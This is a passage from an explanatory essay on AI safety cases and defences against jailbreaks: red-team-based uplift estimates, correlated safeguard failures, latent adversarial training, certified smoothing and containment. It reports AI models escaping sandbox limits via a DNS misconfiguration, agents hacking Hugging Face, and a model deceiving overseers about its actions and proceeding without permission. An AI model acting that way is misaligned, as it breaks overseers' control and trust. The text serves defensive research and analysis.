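- The claim defines "safe enough". In their example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million.
- The argument breaks this claim into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence, such as test results and red-teaming reports, supports the smaller claims.
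- The scope and assumptions state when the argument holds, for instance who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

The assumptions can expire. The example allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

The easiest safety argument for developers to make is that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They can no longer make that argument for a model that finds software flaws better than most experts, so its safety case has to show that the safeguards work.

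### A safety case against jailbreaks

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a case for a hypothetical developer. The top claim is that the model adds less than a threshold *T* to the expected harm from misuse. Simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. The only people whose misuse the model would make much more dangerous are novices, who have little expertise and less than $30,000. Experts on the threat supply the evidence.
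2. Getting past the safeguards takes novices a long time. The developer measures this by having a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests.
3. The red team is at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the novices will be. This step rests on unknown attacks.
4. After losing that much time, few novices will succeed in causing harm. A numerical "uplift model" supplies the estimate.
5. If the safeguards weaken, the developer will notice and correct the problem within a month, before the risk passes *T*.
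6. The developer will keep the safeguards running for as long as the model is available.

The third step is the weakest because the red team can report only the attacks it found. A novice also doesn't need to be skilled at jailbreaking if an expert has posted a universal jailbreak online. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, using attacks that appear on social media and black markets, and they rely on the fifth step to limit the damage.

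To see how the uplift model works, suppose 100 novices a year attempt some attack, and finding a way past the safeguards takes two months. A novice willing to spend three months in total then has one month left to use the language model.

| Time a novice will spend | Novices per year | Success without the model | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
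| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The model adds 0.73 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.30 with them. If *T* is 0.4, the model is acceptable with working safeguards. Each month in which a public jailbreak makes them useless adds about 0.036 attacks, so the model remains acceptable with two such months a year but not three. If every repair takes a week, it remains acceptable with up to 12 failures a year.

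The developer can calculate this allowance without knowing what any of the jailbreaks will look like. But the two-month figure comes from the red team, and the allowance is too generous if attackers are faster. The allowance also covers only the failures the developer notices, and someone who keeps a jailbreak private may use it for much longer than a month.

### OpenAI's guidelines and the critics

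OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and said they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

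The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They mainly address models that misbehave during training, not users who jailbreak them. They still show how a company can prepare for its own argument to be wrong. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the team must reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If a newly discovered flaw might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

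In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, but complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

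In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz also called the guidelines a good list of aspirations that wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and said he worried about their tendency to enumerate risks. The same worry applies to jailbreaks, since a team can deal with every hazard on its list and still miss one that nobody thought to add.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of engineered systems, argue more broadly that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the practice it refers to. Existing proposals mostly argue that a model is safe to release because the developer has found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it without a crash is only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case before training,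 record every hazard and what they did about it, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

Part of this criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues' example, which covers the months after release in detail but includes little about how the developer trained the model. Those earlier decisions do matter. Qi and colleagues showed that a change in training can make refusals much less dependent on the first few words of a reply. But AI developers can seldom calculate how a change in the training data will affect refusals, whereas aircraft designers can calculate how a thicker wing will behave. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a wing. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly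 for such systems.

They also report an objection from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Anyone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to look for support and overlook problems. OpenAI's required dissent could counter this if its author is free to block a run. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the engineering industries that already use them, although most practitioners consider them effective.

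### Layers that fail together

Many safety cases will rely on defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards together. Suppose a model has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.1\%$$

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses are the same attacks, 5% of the total, which every layer misses. Each layer also misses 5 of the remaining 95 percentage points, independently of the others. The share that gets through is then

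$$0.05+0.95\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3\approx5.01\%$$

This is 50 times as high, although each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help. A much cruder layer that misses 30% of attacks, but fails independently of the others, would cut the total to about 1.5%.

A developer can check for this problem by testing the second layer on attacks that got past the first. If the layers are independent, the second should miss about 10 in every 100 of these attacks, but with the shared blind spot it would miss about 53. This test uses only attacks that someone has already found, so the layers may share other blind spots that it doesn't reveal. Such failures do happen in practice. British testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, each of which had to get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers.

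Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment methods are likely to fail under the same conditions. They assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions, including sudden jumps in capability, models that hide their aims during training, emergent misalignment, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations.

Three of the methods share nearly all their weaknesses. The first is training on human ratings, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The second replaces most of the human ratings with ratings from another model, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are easy to add to the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, which is also why they fail together. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than the number of methods suggests.

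Dung and Mai find that two other methods, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that hides its aims. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction, and could counter the persona behind emergent misalignment. But both methods still depend on how the model generalises from alignment training, the condition most closely related to jailbreaks among the seven. Only one of the seven methods avoids this dependence: Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little incentive to build it.

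Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards around the model, so their results don't show how often a classifier and the model it protects miss the same attacks. Their advice still follows from the arithmetic: a method that fails under different conditions from the others can add more protection than a more reliable method that fails when they do.

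### Attacking the network from inside

Adversarial training needs examples of the attack it is meant to stop. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to do without them. They split a network into its early layers *f* and its later layers *g*. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the most damaging small change δ to its input, and latent adversarial training does the same for changes to the activity between the two parts:

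$$\text{ordinary: } \min_{\text{weights}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\text{error}\big(g(f(x+\delta))\big)\qquad \text{latent: } \min_{\text{weights}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\text{error}\big(g(f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

In the earlier example of a refusal-escape direction, a model refused a harmful request until the wording raised an irrelevant quantity *c* from 0 to 8. A red team would have to find wording that raises *c*. Latent training can raise *c* directly and teach the model to keep refusing, even if nobody ever finds such wording. However, no real input could produce some of the states that latent training creates, so it also trains the model against failures that could never happen.

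To test the method on failures it had not seen, the researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They then trained the classifier further without showing it the triggers, and attacked it with 18 methods not used in training. On a measure that combines robustness with accuracy on ordinary images, latent training brought 68% more improvement than ordinary adversarial training, both against the new attacks and against trojans set off by a small patch. It brought only 1.5% more against trojans set off by something that occurs naturally in photographs.

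The gains were much smaller for a classifier that looked for descriptions of injuries in text. Latent training did 1.1% better against attacks written by people and 1.0% better against trojans. The rival method may have been harder to beat here, because it already perturbed the numbers that represent each token instead of the words.

Latent adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because it covers only changes to one chosen layer, up to a chosen size ε, and nobody knows which real inputs stay within that limit. The layer was also chosen by testing several for accuracy and robustness, which is harder for a developer who has no example of the failure to be prevented. In some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more likely to respond to its trojan. A developer can therefore use the method as an additional defence, but has to check that it hasn't made the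 model more vulnerable.

### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the system's decision. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, began with image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that a classifier can add random noise to many copies of a picture, label each copy, and take the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, no change with a total size below

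$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 1.16. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a change of only 0.003 in each value on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee holds against every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented, but not against a larger change or a rotated picture.

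Text needs a different kind of noise because it is made of discrete tokens. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, changes random characters, which can obscure the request's meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides random tokens instead. The system makes many copies of the user's message, each showing only *k* of its *N* tokens, and leaves the developer's instructions intact. The model either refuses or accepts each copy, and the system follows the majority.

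An attacker who changes *r* tokens can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. The share of copies that show none is

$$q=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If the model refuses a share *p* of the copies before the attack, it must still refuse at least *p* − (1 − *q*) of them afterwards. If that share is more than half, the refusal is certain to survive. The table shows how many tokens of a 50-token message an attacker can change without overturning the refusal, when the model refuses every copy before the attack.

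| Tokens shown in each copy | Changed tokens the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 25 | 0 |

The guarantee is strongest when the model receives very little of the request. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to judge requests from fragments. They report that, on Llama 3, their defence cut the success rate of attacks using optimised strings from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that change characters.

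Those test results don't depend on the proof. The certificate itself is flawed, however, because the condition that Cheng and colleagues print is equivalent to requiring that *p* − (1 − *q*) be above zero instead of above a half. If each copy shows ten of the 50 tokens and the model refuses every copy, the printed condition would certify the refusal against 40 changed tokens, when the argument above supports only three. A developer who used this condition in a safety case would be claiming a guarantee that doesn't exist.

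Even a correct certificate would cover few real jailbreaks. The automatic attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2023 could set up to thirty tokens, and someone who rewrites a request as a story changes nearly all of its tokens. Certification also takes a lot of computation. If each copy shows ten tokens, certifying two changed tokens with 99.9% confidence takes about 47 copies that all agree, and certifying three takes about 1,700. If the copies disagree too much, the system abstains.

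A more basic difficulty is that changing one word can change the right answer. If "cake" becomes "bomb" in a question about how to make a cake, a correct system must change its decision, but a certificate that covers one changed token would require the decision to stay the same. When each copy shows ten of 50 tokens, 80% of the copies omit the decisive word, so the majority vote may not take it into account. A tiny change to an image's pixels doesn't change what the picture means, but there is no equally safe measure of a tiny change in text.

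### Limiting the harm from failures nobody foresaw

Other measures reduce the expected loss, *a s L* in the earlier formula, without changing the chance that an attack succeeds. They lower the share of attackers *a* or the damage per success *L*, or they shorten the time for which a jailbreak works.

Limiting a model's access reduces the damage it can do. A jailbroken model can't delete a company's files if it has no access to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by isolating untrusted code more strongly, restricting network connections and reducing the standing privileges in its research systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and accepted significant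 delays to its research.

These limits also failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Developers can limit a model's access without predicting how it will misbehave, but the barrier has to work, and a capable model can search it for flaws much as an attacker searches for ways around refusals.

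Staged release keeps the number of users small while the developer is still learning how a model behaves. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it reaches the public. This process stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that a review can catch problems that show up in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because staff have little reason to look for them while doing their jobs, and a small group of users may never send an input that triggers one.

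Developers need to repeat their tests after every later change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI found the weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 this way. Even changes meant to improve robustness need testing. When Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers against one standard type of small pixel change, most of the resulting versions became less robust to other kinds of attack. A developer who tested only against those pixel changes would have recorded an improvement.

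Reporting channels matter because outsiders will find some failures first. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might spend. A report from Amazon's researchers led Anthropic to retrain Fable 5's classifier. Payments work better when the finder wants money or credit than when the finder wants to use the jailbreak.

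Once a failure is reported, how much harm follows depends on how quickly the developer repairs it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds new jailbreaks to its training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took about two weeks. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the developer could have about six failures a year if each repair took two weeks, and more than 80 if each took a day. But fast repairs can introduce new faults, and a developer who patches every day has little time to retest.

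When a repair would take too long, the developer can withdraw the model. The systems that run OpenAI's research models have a control that can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic shut off Fable 5, a released model, for everyone, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost it for more than two weeks. Both companies could do this because they controlled the computers that ran the models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it, so the developer has to allow for undiscovered jailbreaks when deciding whether to publish.
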